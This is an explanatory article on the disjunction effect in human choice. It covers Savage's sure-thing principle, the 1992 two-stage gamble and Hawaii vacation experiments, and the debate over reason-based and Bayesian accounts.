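# The disjunction effect in human decision-making: the experiments, the sure-thing principle and the dispute over Bayesian models

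## The sure-thing principle and the law of total probability

In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir reported that most people accepted a second gamble when they learned that they had won the first, and most accepted when they learned that they had lost, but most refused when they did not know the result. This pattern is called the disjunction effect. The refusals are puzzling because the first gamble could only have been won or lost, and most people were willing to play on after either result.

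The disjunction effect seems to violate the sure-thing principle, which many theorists treat as close to self-evident. Under this principle, if you would choose an option knowing that an event happened, and would also choose it knowing that the event did not happen, you should choose it without knowing whether it happened.

### Savage's principle

The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the sure-thing principle in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. In the second edition, Savage (1972) introduces it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a piece of property and believes that the next presidential election bears on the purchase. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy now, although he does not know who will win. The principle applies even if his reasons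 differ between the two cases, such as lower taxes in one and public building works in the other. Savage conceded that people can seldom settle a decision this way. But apart perhaps from the assumption that preferences form a consistent ordering, he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance".

Savage uses an omelet to explain several terms that recur throughout the debate. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. "Good" and "rotten" are the possible states of the world, and an event is any set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to you, such as getting a six-egg omelet or losing five good eggs. An act assigns a consequence to every state. For example, breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives you a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if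 it is rotten. Preferring one act to another means, roughly, that you would choose it if those were your only two options.

With a probability for each event, an act becomes a prospect, a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The gamble of 1992 was the prospect of winning $200 or losing $100 with even odds. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, where utility is a number for how much the person values the outcome. Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*, write it as

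U(f) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and classical theory has the person choose whichever prospect scores highest. This leaves plenty of room for taste. Someone who values every dollar equally puts the gamble at plus $50 and accepts it. Someone to whom a loss of $100 matters more than a gain of $200 refuses, and is just as rational by the theory's standard.

### Why an expected-utility maximiser obeys the principle

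Let f be the act of accepting the second gamble and g the act of refusing it. Let E be the event that the first gamble was a win, and p the probability of E. The expected utility of accepting splits into two parts:

U(f) = p × U(f given E) + (1 − p) × U(f given not-E)

The expected utility of refusing splits the same way, with the same p. Subtract one line from the other and write D for the advantage of accepting over refusing:

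D = p × D(given E) + (1 − p) × D(given not-E)

The advantage of an option under uncertainty is the average of its advantages given each outcome, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. If both advantages are positive, their average is too, which proves the sure-thing principle. For example, if accepting is better by 6 units after a win and by 2 units after a loss, it is better by 4 units at even odds and by 2.4 units if the probability of a loss is 90%.

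The proof holds for any p, so a person need not know the odds or agree with anyone else about them. It also holds for any utility function, so no degree of risk aversion can by itself lead an expected-utility maximiser to accept after a win, accept after a loss and refuse when the outcome is unknown. The argument extends to more than two events, provided that they are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility.

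The subtraction works, however, only if p is the same in both lines, which means that the choice must not change the probability of the event. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells a counterexample by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who changed the election in Savage's example to one for mayor. The businessman now believes that buying the property would help the Democrat win, and that a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city whether he buys or not. Suppose buying is worth 10 and not buying 8 if the Republican wins, against −90 and −92 if the Democrat wins. Buying is better by 2 in either case. But if buying raises the Democrat's chances from 20 to 50 per cent, the expected utility is −40 for buying and −12 for not buying. He should therefore not buy before the election, even though he would buy after it whoever won.

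Jeffrey's remedy was to apply the principle only where events are independent of acts. Pearl, a computer scientist, thinks this is too restrictive, since acts and events are often correlated without one causing the other, as when people of one sex are more likely to seek a treatment. He requires only causal independence, written P(E | do(f)) = P(E | do(g)) for an event E and acts f and g, where "do" marks an act that someone performs rather than one that is merely observed. In a set of records, smokers may do better than non-smokers among men and among women, yet worse overall, because the proportions of men and women differ between smokers and non-smokers. This is called Simpson's paradox. Pearl argues that no such reversal can arise between two acts if neither changes the proportions.

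The two-stage gamble meets the condition by construction. The first bet is over before the participant decides on the second, so that choice cannot affect the first bet's outcome.

### The axiom and the informal principle

Savage left the businessman's rule as "a loose one" rather than making it a postulate. The rule refers to what a person knows, and he thought "knowing" would bring in undefined terms that needed further postulates. He wanted to derive probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts alone, so he wrote a postulate, P2, that refers only to preferences. Under P2, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, your preference between them must stay the same when those shared consequences are replaced by any others that the two acts also share.

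One test of P2 draws a ball from an urn devised by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, which Esponda and Vespa (2023) use in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportion. In one question you choose between $10 on "red or blue" and $10 on "yellow or blue". In another you choose between $10 on red and $10 on yellow. A blue ball pays the same whichever option you take, $10 in the first question and nothing in the second, so under P2 it should not affect your choice. Anyone who prefers the option with red in one question should prefer it in the other. People typically choose "yellow or blue" and then red, the options with known odds. They violate P2 without being told anything about the ball drawn.

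The businessman's case does not match P2, because he is weighing only two acts and P2 concerns four, as Pawitan and Lee point out in *On rereading Savage* (2021). In *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2* (2017), Liu showed that P2 implies the informal principle if preferences are transitive. Suppose you prefer f to g given E and also given not-E. Start with f and replace its consequences with g's where E holds. By P2, this is no improvement. Replacing the remaining consequences is no improvement either, and it turns the act into g, so f was at least as good as g.

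The informal sure-thing principle does not imply P2. In Liu's counterexample, a person would rather have either of two prizes, a or b, for certain than a bet in which the prize depends on E. Whether this person prefers a or b when E holds therefore depends on what they would get when E fails, which P2 forbids. They never violate the informal principle, because no act in the example is preferred to another both given E and given not-E. Ellsberg's choices are therefore evidence against P2 but not for a disjunction effect, and figures from one literature should not be used in the other.

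The gamble experiments test the informal principle. Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, puts it in terms of time: if you know today what you will decide tomorrow, when you will know more, you should make the same decision today. He assumes that your interests stay the same overnight and that you know you will be at least as well informed tomorrow. In the experiments, the participants who learn the result stand in for tomorrow's decision-maker, and those who do not learn it stand in for today's. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, separate two senses of knowing an event, one in which everything is settled and one in which the person takes the event as given while other things stay open. A participant who has just won the first gamble knows the result in the second sense, since the next toss could still go either way.

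Savage allowed his postulates to be read either as a prediction of what people do or as a standard of consistency. He called the predictive reading "crude and shallow", and said that his main use for the postulates was "to police my own decisions for consistency". An experiment can refute the prediction directly, but it bears on the standard only if people still want to keep their choices after noticing that they conflict.

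### The law of total probability

The other rule in the dispute, the law of total probability, belongs to probability theory and does not prescribe choices. Under this law, the probability of an act is the average of its probabilities given each possible event, weighted by how likely each event is. If it rains on 30 mornings in 100, and a commuter catches the bus on half of the wet mornings and a fifth of the dry ones, that makes 15 bus rides in the rain and 14 in the dry, or 29 per cent of mornings overall. With those two rates fixed, the overall figure must lie between 20 and 50 per cent, however often it rains.

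For the gamble, with W for a win, L for a loss and G for accepting the second bet, the law reads

P(G) = P(W) × P(G | W) + P(L) × P(G | L)

Many researchers have applied the law of total probability to acceptance rates from the experiment. The informed rates are the shares of participants who accept a second gamble after learning that they won or lost the first, and the unknown rate is the share who accept without knowing the outcome. In 1992 the informed rates were 69 per cent after a win and 59 per cent after a loss. The unknown rate was 36 per cent, far below any weighted average of the other two. The disjunction effect is this group pattern of an unknown rate below both informed rates. Its discovery led some theorists to give up classical probability as a description of thought.

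Filling in the formula this way also requires the averaging assumption, which is that the unknown rate must be a weighted average of the two informed rates. The commuter's three figures all describe the same hundred mornings, and he could see the weather on every one. The law does not determine how often he would take the bus on mornings when his blinds were down. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024), in *The Disjunction Effect Does Not Violate the Law of Total Probability*, object to the averaging assumption because telling people the result changes the probability distribution, and the law relates only probabilities within a single distribution. Broekaert, Busemeyer and Pothos favour a non-classical model, but in *The Disjunction Effect in two-stage simulated gambles* (2020) they ask readers to take "violation" of the law as shorthand for the violation of a prediction derived from it.

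The proof about expected utility and the law of total probability both involve weighted averages, which may be why people confuse them. The proof uses an average of how much better one option is than another for a single person, while the law uses an average of how often an act occurs. A person's advantage from accepting a gamble can fall from 6 units to 4 without changing what that person does, and a group's acceptance rate of 59 per cent is little evidence of how strongly any member wanted to play.

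### Bayesian models and experimental designs

Giocoli, in *From Wald to Savage*, a history of how economists adopted the idea, describes the Bayesian agent as one who maximises subjective expected utility and revises beliefs by Bayes's rule. Here, a Bayesian model is one in which beliefs are classical probabilities, learning is conditioning on evidence, and choice follows expected utility, with or without random error. Conditioning means keeping only the cases that fit what you have learned. If you learn only that the commuter took the bus this morning, 29 of his 100 mornings remain, 15 of them wet, and your probability of rain rises from 30 to about 52 per cent.

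Without the allowance for error, the proof above applies to every person in the model, so nobody commits an individual violation, which is to choose one way in both informed conditions and the other way in the unknown condition. Once error is allowed, some people will do so by accident. If participants accept with probability 0.6 in every condition, the chance that one of them accepts after a win, accepts after a loss and refuses without knowing the outcome is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about one in seven. Yet the group's rate is 60 per cent in every condition, so there is no disjunction effect. Broekaert and colleagues similarly treat each answer as a chance draw from an underlying tendency, so one person's three answers prove little on their own. The claim that no Bayesian model can produce the disjunction effect concerns rates, and it depends on the averaging assumption.

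Researchers have run the experiments in two designs. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one condition. A third of them might learn of a win, a third of a loss, and the rest learn nothing. One answer can't influence another, but the researcher can compare only the three group rates and never sees how one person would have answered all three questions. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every condition, so the researcher can count individual violations directly, but earlier answers may affect later ones. Someone who has accepted after both a win and a loss may notice that this implies accepting when the outcome is unknown, and someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to be consistent.

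## The original gamble and vacation experiments

Tversky and Shafir ran the gamble experiment in both designs and added a problem about a student who can buy a holiday while waiting for an exam result. Every choice was hypothetical, and Broekaert and colleagues point out that none of the students in the 1992 gamble experiment could win or lose real money.

### The two-stage gamble

*Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) gives the wording of the problem. The win version asked students to imagine that they had just won a game of chance with even odds of winning $200 or losing $100, and to decide whether to accept a second, identical gamble. In the lose version, they had lost $100. In the unknown version, the coin had already been tossed, but they would learn the result only after deciding about the second gamble. They would learn it whatever they decided, so they could not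 avoid bad news by refusing.

The same 98 students answered the win version first, the lose version a week later and the unknown version ten days after that. Tversky and Shafir mixed these problems in with similar ones so that the connection between the versions would not be obvious, and told the students to treat each decision separately. These precautions mattered because *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* reports that people obey the sure-thing principle once they are aware of what they would choose given each outcome.

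In this within-subjects experiment, every student met the unknown version last. By then 17 days had passed, and students might simply have lost interest in imaginary gambling. The between-subjects experiment does not have this problem. It had about 71 students in each group, and the acceptance rates were almost the same:

| Result of the first gamble | Same 98 students | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
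| Won | 69% | 69% |
| Lost | 59% | 57% |
| Unknown | 36% | 38% |

Neither the order of the questions nor a wish to be consistent with earlier answers can therefore explain the low acceptance rate in the unknown condition. But the separate groups were fairly small. If the true acceptance rates after a loss and in the unknown condition were equal, two groups of 71 would still differ by 19 points or more about one time in forty. Broekaert and colleagues report that later researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect in gambles.

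Tversky and Shafir wrote that this pattern "clearly violates Savage's STP", meaning the sure-thing principle. But the principle applies to one person's choices, and the majorities who accepted after a win and after a loss need not consist of the same people. Of the 98 students, 68 accepted after a win and 58 after a loss. At least 28 must have accepted in both cases (68 + 58 − 98 = 28), but the totals don't require more than that. In the unknown condition 35 students accepted, and all 28 could have been among them. The three group rates could therefore have occurred even if every student had obeyed the principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens make the same point about the separate groups, where there are no individual records to show whether anyone violated it.

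### How individual students answered

Such records exist for the 98 students. Three questions with two possible answers each allow eight sets of answers, and Broekaert and colleagues list the share of students who gave each set. Each share fits only one whole number of students out of 98, which gives the counts below. The last column is calculated from the three group rates, as explained later.

| After a win | After a loss | Unknown | Students | Expected if the three answers were unrelated |
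|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | Refuse | 26 | 25.9 |
| Accept | Accept | Accept | 14 | 14.4 |
| Accept | Refuse | Refuse | 17 | 17.8 |
| Accept | Refuse | Accept | 11 | 9.9 |
| Refuse | Accept | Refuse | 12 | 11.4 |
| Refuse | Accept | Accept | 6 | 6.3 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 8 | 7.9 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Accept | 4 | 4.4 |

Fewer than half of the students, 40 of 98, accepted after both a win and a loss. Of those 40, 26 refused in the unknown condition, which was the most common set of answers. Another 4 refused in both informed conditions but accepted in the unknown one. These 30 students, 31 per cent of the total, violated the sure-thing principle. The principle does not constrain the choice in the unknown condition for the 46 students who accepted in only one of the informed conditions, because someone who would play after a win but not after a loss may reasonably accept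 or refuse without knowing the outcome.

The 26 students who accepted in both informed conditions but refused in the unknown condition account for fewer than half of its 63 refusals. Another 29 refusals came from students who had accepted in only one informed condition, and 8 from students who refused every time. But these 37 students had also refused in at least one informed condition, which lowered the informed acceptance rates too. There were 23 fewer acceptances in the unknown condition than after a loss, and 33 fewer than after a win. The 26 students who switched to refusing, less the 4 who switched to accepting, account for 22 of the 23 and 22 of the 33.

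If the 26 had accepted in the unknown condition, as the principle requires, the acceptance rate there would have been 61 out of 98, or 62 per cent. That is between the rates after a win and after a loss, so there would have been no disjunction effect. If the 4 had also obeyed the principle and refused, the rate would have been 58 per cent, one student short of the rate after a loss.

Tversky and Shafir judged the principle by comparing the 26 students who accepted in both informed conditions but refused when they did not know the outcome with the 14 who accepted all three times. Broekaert and colleagues object that this comparison has no bearing on the group effect. A student who accepts every time adds one acceptance to each of the three totals, which leaves the differences between the rates unchanged. The students who lower the unknown rate relative to at least one informed rate are those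 who refused when they did not know the outcome but accepted in both informed conditions (26 students in 1992) or in only one (17 and 12). The opposite kinds, which raise the unknown rate, numbered 4, 11 and 6. A group could therefore show a disjunction effect without any student violating the principle, if enough students who accepted in only one informed condition refused when they did not know the outcome. In the 1992 data, however, those students made little difference to the gap between the unknown rate and the rate after a loss.

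Some of the 26 may have broken the principle by accident, but Shafir and colleagues say that the students' unreliability cannot account for the pattern. Of the students who refused just once, 26 did so in the unknown condition, 11 after a loss and 6 after a win. These counts are evidence against the simplest version of the unreliability explanation, in which students are equally inclined to accept in all three conditions and sometimes waver, because single refusals would then be equally likely in each condition.

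The last column of the table is a test of a different idea, that students were less inclined to accept in the unknown condition but that each answer was otherwise a separate roll of the dice. If so, the expected number of students with a given set of answers comes from multiplying the group rates. For accepting, accepting and then refusing it is

98 × 0.694 × 0.592 × 0.643 ≈ 26

and 26 students answered that way. The other seven counts are just as close, none of them much more than one student away from its expected value. Knowing how a student had answered after a win and after a loss was no help in predicting the answer in the unknown condition. Of the 40 who had accepted twice, 35 per cent accepted again. So did 37 per cent of the 46 who had accepted once, and 33 per cent of the 12 who had refused twice.

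This is surprising, because people differ in their taste for gambling, and one would expect those who accepted twice to accept more often than those who refused twice. The sample of 98 students, with just 12 in the last group, may be too small to show a modest link. Still, the individual answers add almost nothing to the three group rates. The 26 may have refused because they shared a way of thinking, but the count would be the same if all 98 had been more reluctant to gamble when they did not know the result. In either case, something about not knowing made students less willing to play.

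Tversky and Shafir thought that students who did not know the result of the first gamble lacked a definite reason to play again. They supported this with a version in which the first gamble paid either $300 or $600, where not knowing the result did not make students less likely to play again. They applied the same idea to the vacation problem, where a student might take a trip as a reward for passing an exam or as a consolation for failing it.

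### The vacation problem

In the pending version, 66 undergraduates imagined that they had just taken a tough qualifying exam at the end of the autumn term. They felt tired and run-down and were not sure that they had passed. If they had failed, they would have to retake it a couple of months later, after the Christmas holidays. They could now buy a very attractive five-day Christmas package in Hawaii at an exceptionally low price. The offer would expire the next day, one day before the grade came out.

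The students could buy the package, decline it, or pay a $5 non-refundable fee to keep the right to buy it at the same price once they knew the result. Two other groups, of 67 students each, read a version in which they had just learned that they had passed or failed. They had the same three options, although they had no result to wait for.

| | Passed | Failed | Result pending |
|---|---|---|---|
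| Bought the package | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Declined it | 16% | 12% | 7% |
| Paid $5 to decide later | 30% | 31% | 61% |

The buying rates show a disjunction effect, but the vacation problem, unlike the gamble, let students pay to postpone the decision. In the gamble, students who did not know the result could only accept or refuse, and 64 per cent refused, compared with 31 per cent after a win and 41 per cent after a loss. In the vacation problem, refusals became less common under uncertainty. With the result pending, 93 per cent of students either bought the package or paid to keep it available, compared with 84 per cent of those who had passed and 88 per cent of those who had failed. Uncertainty led students to postpone the decision rather than give up the trip. Mistakes are also less expensive in the vacation problem. Someone who wrongly refuses the gamble gives up a bet worth $50 on average,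 while a student who pays the fee and then buys the package anyway loses $5.

In classical decision theory, paying the fee to wait for the result makes sense only if the result might change the student's decision. Suppose the trip is worth $300 more than its price if the student passes but $100 less than its price if the student fails, and both results are equally likely. Buying at once is then worth $100 on average. Paying the fee is worth $145, which is an average of $150 minus the $5 fee, because the student can let the offer lapse after failing. But if the trip is worth more than its price after either result, the student will buy it anyway and the fee is wasted. The fee is also wasted if the student would decline either way.

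Most of the students who paid might have acted differently after passing than after failing, if those who wanted the vacation as a reward for passing were not the ones who wanted it as a consolation for failing. To find out, Tversky and Shafir gave another 123 students both the pass and the fail versions and asked whether they would buy the package in each case. Two thirds made the same choice both times. Shafir and colleagues contrast the third whose choice depended on the result with the more than 60 per cent who paid to wait for it.

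A short calculation shows the smallest share of students who must have paid for a result that would not have changed their choice. Out of every 100 students, 67 would choose alike after passing and after failing, and 33 would not. With the result pending, 61 paid the fee. Even if all 33 whose choice depended on the result were among them, that leaves 28 who did not need to know it:

0.67 + 0.61 − 1 = 0.28

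If some of the 33 did not pay, the share is larger.

The calculation assumes that the groups are comparable, because none of the 66 students also answered the pass and fail versions. If two thirds of the 66 would also have made the same choice whether they passed or failed, the minimum is 28 per cent. Because the groups are small, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 14 to 42 per cent.

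The students who checked their choices also had fewer options. They could only buy or not buy, whereas students in the main experiment could also pay $5 to decide later, and about 30 per cent of them did so even when they already knew their exam result. They may have wanted time to think, to look at their finances or to ask a friend along, and students whose result was pending may have had the same reasons. At the extreme, the 30 per cent who would have paid in any case and the 33 per cent whose choice depended on the result could together account for all of the 61 per cent who paid while their result was pending. That would require nearly every student in the second group to pay, and almost no overlap between the two groups.

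This possibility weakens the argument that the 28 per cent were paying for useless information. But the rise in paying from 30 to 61 per cent is still clear evidence that the pending result made students want to wait.

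## The view that people fail to think through each outcome

Not knowing a result led students to refuse a gamble and put off a holiday that many of them would have wanted either way. Tversky and Shafir attributed this to a failure of reasoning. Students who did not know the result of the first gamble could have considered what they would do after a win and after a loss, and noticed when the answer was the same. Tversky and Shafir thought that many students did not do this, and that they refused because they looked for a definite reason to play and found none.

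This explanation combines two claims, that people choose more readily when they have a clear reason and that they are reluctant to work through each possible outcome. Either claim could be true without the other, and later researchers have tried to find out which one explains the effect.

### Choosing for a reason

Shafir and colleagues propose that people facing a hard choice often look for reasons that would justify it to themselves or to others. They call this reason-based choice, and they use "reason" to mean any factor or motive that affects the decision, whether or not the person could put it into words. Classical theory instead assumes that people choose the option they value most.

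In the two-stage gamble, the reason for playing again depends on the first result. A student who has won is $200 up and would still be $100 up after losing the second gamble. A student who has lost is $100 down, and the second gamble is a chance to "get out of the red", which many people prefer to accepting a sure loss. A student who does not know the result knows that one of these reasons applies, but not which one. Tversky and Shafir thought that "either this reason or that one" persuades people less than a single definite reason. The same applies to the holiday, which is a reward after one result and a consolation after the other.

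Other experiments support the idea that people put off a choice when they lack a decisive reason. In one described by Shafir and colleagues, students imagined a one-day sale with a popular Sony CD player at $99. Of these students, 66 per cent would buy it and 34 per cent would wait to learn more about the various models. When other students read that the shop also had a top-of-the-line Aiwa player for $169, 27 per cent chose each player and 46 per cent would wait. A student who prefers the Sony to waiting should not start to prefer waiting because the shop also stocks an Aiwa. When the second player was an inferior Aiwa at $105, which made the Sony look better, only 24 per cent would wait.

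Students behaved similarly when the choice was real. In one experiment, 80 students each earned $1.50 by filling in a questionnaire. Half were offered a metal pen in exchange for the money, and 75 per cent of them accepted. The other half could exchange the money for either the same pen or a pair of plastic ones, and only 47 per cent made either exchange. Every student saw the pens and learned that each prize usually cost a little over $2, so the extra offer gave them no information about what the metal pen was worth.

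These results don't carry over directly to the gamble. Buying one CD player means giving up the other, whereas the two reasons for gambling favour the same act. The shop experiment is evidence that people hold back when their reasons conflict. To explain the gamble, Tversky and Shafir need the stronger claim that people hold back even when their reasons differ but favour the same act.

Shafir and colleagues also concede that explanations based on reasons are typically vague. Almost anything can count as a reason, so a theorist can find one for any decision after the fact. The idea therefore needs a test it could fail.

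### A first gamble with no losing side

Tversky and Shafir devised such a test by adding $400 to both results of the first gamble, so that it paid either $600 or $300, and leaving the second gamble unchanged. Even a participant who won only $300 and then lost the second gamble would end up $200 ahead. Participants now had the same reason to play the second gamble whatever the first result, because they could not end up with an overall loss.

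They divided 171 participants equally into three groups. Of those who learned that they had won $300, 69 per cent accepted the second gamble, compared with 75 per cent of those who had won $600 and 73 per cent of those who did not know which they had won. When separate groups were given the original problem, only 38 per cent of those who did not know the result accepted.

If people simply disliked betting while they waited for news, they should have been reluctant here too. With only 57 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of about ten points, but probably not one as large as the 19-point gap between the loss and unknown groups in the original.

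Besides giving participants a single reason, the new version removed any chance of an overall loss. In the original problem, students who did not know the result could lose $200 overall, which may have discouraged them from playing. But this risk was greater for the students who knew they had lost, and most of them played. Fear of a larger loss can therefore explain the effect only if it is stronger in people who may have lost than in people who know they have.

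### The explanation in numbers

Tversky and Shafir also expressed their explanation in terms of prospect theory, a theory of risky choice that Tversky had developed with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they had before the bet, rather than as amounts of total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) write in *Advances in Prospect Theory* that losses matter more to people than gains of the same size, and that people often take risks when the alternative is a sure loss.

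To apply this to the gamble, suppose a gain of x dollars has the value x^0.65 and a loss of x dollars has the value −x^0.75. A gain of $100 is then worth 20.0 and a loss of $100 is worth −31.6. A gain of $200 is worth 31.3, which is less than twice the value of a $100 gain because each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

A student who has won $200 can stop there, which is worth 31.3. If they play, they have even chances of ending $400 up, worth 49.1, or $100 up, worth 20.0. The average is 34.5, so playing is better by 3.2. A student who has lost $100 can stop there, which is worth −31.6. If they play, they have even chances of ending $100 up, worth 20.0, or $200 down, worth −53.2. The average is −16.6, so playing is better by 15.0.

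Broekaert and colleagues explain that Tversky and Shafir treated the unknown condition differently. They proposed that a student with two conflicting reasons in mind loses track of their position and judges the second gamble as if starting from zero. The gamble then has equal chances of a subjective value of 31.3 or −31.6. The average is −0.2, slightly less than the 0 from refusing.

| What the student considers | Value of stopping | Value of playing | Advantage of playing |
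|---|---|---|---|
| Having won $200 | 31.3 | 34.5 | +3.2 |
| Having lost $100 | −31.6 | −16.6 | +15.0 |
| The second gamble alone | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A student who thought both results through would give each a weight of one half. The advantage of playing would be the average of 3.2 and 15.0, or 9.1, and the student would play. This student values gains and losses as the others do but still obeys the sure-thing principle. The violation comes from the change of reference point. In the informed conditions, students count from what they had before the first gamble, while in the unknown condition they count from their current position, whatever it is.

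The values in the table have no units, but they can be converted into sure amounts of money. With these exponents, playing on after a win is as good as walking away with about $233 instead of $200, and playing on after a loss is as good as reducing the loss from $100 to about $42. Playing the second gamble by itself is as bad as losing about eight cents. A person with exactly these values would hardly care whether they played, which is a weak explanation for a refusal rate of 64 per cent. The pattern also holds, more clearly, with the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, an exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses, with losses counting 2.25 times as much. The advantage of playing is then 20.3 after a win, 39.1 after a loss and −11.8 for the second gamble alone, so a person with these values would clearly refuse the second gamble by itself.

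This account has two problems. With either set of values, playing is more attractive after a loss than after a win, but Broekaert and colleagues point out that the 1992 students accepted more often after a win. In Broekaert and colleagues' own experiment, participants did play more after a loss, but they also played less as the stakes rose, which the formula does not allow in either informed condition.

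The other problem comes from Tversky and Shafir's own test. Under the first set of values, a participant who has won $300 gains 3.3 by playing, and one who has won $600 gains 3.0. But a participant who does not know which they have won, and who judges the second gamble alone, would lose 0.2 by playing and should refuse. In the test, 73 per cent accepted, so most participants must have kept their winnings in mind. The account can still hold if people set the first gamble aside only when they do not know whether it left them ahead or behind. That is plausible, but the formula explains only why people might refuse once they ignore the first result, so the account still needs conflicting reasons to explain when they ignore it.

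### Following each branch

The claim about thinking is broader than the claim about reasons. A decision under uncertainty can be pictured as a tree, with a branch for each thing that may turn out to be true. Someone who reasons consequentially works out which option is best on each branch and combines the answers. Shafir and Tversky (1992) argue in *Thinking through uncertainty* that people often fail to consider each branch as they should, and call this nonconsequential reasoning.

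A well-known puzzle shows how people can fail to think through each outcome even when no gambling or money is involved. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Many people answer that there is no way to tell, because they do not know whether Anne is married. But if she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. The answer is yes in both cases, and considering each one in turn is enough to find it.

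The disjunction effect is named after disjunctions, which are either-or statements such as "Anne is married or she is not." In *Uncertainty and the difficulty of thinking through disjunctions*, Shafir (1994) attributes both violations of the sure-thing principle and mistakes in a range of simple reasoning problems to a reluctance to think through disjunctions.

Shafir and Tversky find the same fault in a card problem by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people don't turn over the odd number, although a vowel on its back would break the rule. They would see this if they considered what could be on the back of each card.

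They also apply the idea to the prisoner's dilemma, in which many players cooperated only when they did not know the other player's choice, and to Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. Taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the closed box holds, yet many people would take only the closed one. The charge of faulty reasoning is more doubtful here, since some philosophers defend taking one box on the grounds that people who do so nearly always find the million. That defence does not apply to the students who refused the second gamble in the two-stage experiment, because their decision gave no information about how the first coin had landed.

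Tversky and Shafir had evidence that the students were able to think through each outcome, even if they were reluctant to. In a further test, which Broekaert and colleagues describe, 87 participants saw the unknown version directly after the win and lose versions, on the same page. The disjunction effect disappeared, and the rate for the unknown version was higher than for either of the others, a pattern called the reverse effect.

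The reverse effect need not violate the sure-thing principle. In the original experiment, 86 of the 98 students accepted after at least one result, and the principle allows all of them to accept when the result is unknown. If those 86 had done so and the other 12 had not, the acceptance rate would have been 88 per cent, well above both rates with a known result, without anyone violating the principle.

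Tversky and Shafir took this test to show that people obey the principle once they notice that it applies. Shafir and colleagues conclude that the axioms of rational choice persuade people who see that they are relevant, but do not govern choices when people fail to see this. Savage used his postulates to check his own decisions for consistency. Someone who changes their mind after such a check has accepted the postulates as a standard, which matters to whether their earlier refusal was a mistake.

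However, the 87 participants saw the connection before they answered the unknown version, so none of them had refused it and then changed their minds. Seeing all three questions together may also have suggested to them that the researchers wanted consistent answers. A more direct test would show people their own conflicting choices and ask whether they wanted to revise them. Broekaert and colleagues also found a reverse effect among people who had not yet answered the informed versions and so could not have been drawing on earlier answers.

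### Missing reasons or reluctance to think

The $300 or $600 gamble suggests a way to test whether the disjunction effect comes from a failure to think ahead or from having different reasons for a choice under each outcome. If people don't think ahead when an outcome is unknown, the effect should be the same whether the possible outcomes give them one reason or two. If the effect depends on the reasons being different, it should shrink when there is only one.

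Li, Jiang and colleagues (2012) varied the number of reasons behind the informed choices in *A test of "reason-based" and "reluctance-to-think" accounts of the disjunction effect*. The disjunction effect was smaller when only one reason was available, as the reason-based account implies.

Wang, Li and Fang (2011), in *Re-examining reasons leading to violations of Savage's sure-thing principle under uncertainty*, first gave 60 participants in Singapore a scenario like the vacation problem and asked for ratings instead of yes-or-no choices. The average rating was 5.18 for those told to imagine that they had passed the exam, 3.13 if they had failed and 4.13 if they did not know. Not knowing made almost no difference, since the midpoint of the two informed ratings is 4.16. But the participants were evidently much less keen on the holiday after failing than after passing, whereas the American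 students of 1992 had bought it at nearly the same rate after either result. If failing was a reason to stay at home, the participants did not have two different reasons for going, and the scenario did not test the disjunction effect as Tversky and Shafir meant it.

In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues wrote new scenarios about promoting a product and about performance at work, with a one-reason and a two-reason version of each. Every participant gave ratings for when the event was known to have happened, when it was known not to have happened, and when the outcome was unknown. With two reasons, the rating in the unknown condition differed from the average of the ratings in the two known conditions by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect based on about 80 people. With one reason, the difference was close to zero.

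These comparisons use a looser criterion for a violation than the principle does. An unknown rating can differ from the midpoint of the informed ratings and still lie between them, as it would if people thought one event more likely than the other. However, Wang and colleagues report that participants with two reasons violated the principle and those with one reason did not.

Both teams favour reasons over reluctance as the explanation, but their results rule out only a strong form of reluctance, in which people give no thought at all to an unknown outcome. Suppose that people will notice an obvious reason but will not consider each outcome separately to look for one. With $300 or $600 already won, "I can't end up behind" is obvious. With $200 won or $100 lost, a student must imagine a win and decide, then imagine a loss and decide, before discovering that the two decisions are the same.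 A reluctant thinker would therefore accept the gamble in the first case and refuse it in the second. On this milder view, both claims help explain the effect, because people need to think through the outcomes when the reasons differ but are reluctant to do so.

The individual answers from 1992 give little support to either claim. The 40 students who accepted after both results were about as likely as the other students to refuse when they did not know the result. If the students who refused had lost sight of reasons they would otherwise have acted on, one might expect the effect to be concentrated among those 40. Unless the sample is too small to show the difference, not knowing the result affected the students more generally than this explanation implies.

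### Waiting for useless information

If people want a definite reason before they act, they should also be willing to wait or pay for information that supplies one, even if it will not change what they do. Shafir and colleagues interpret the vacation problem this way. For a student who would go to Hawaii after either exam result, the $5 fee buys only a definite reason for the trip.

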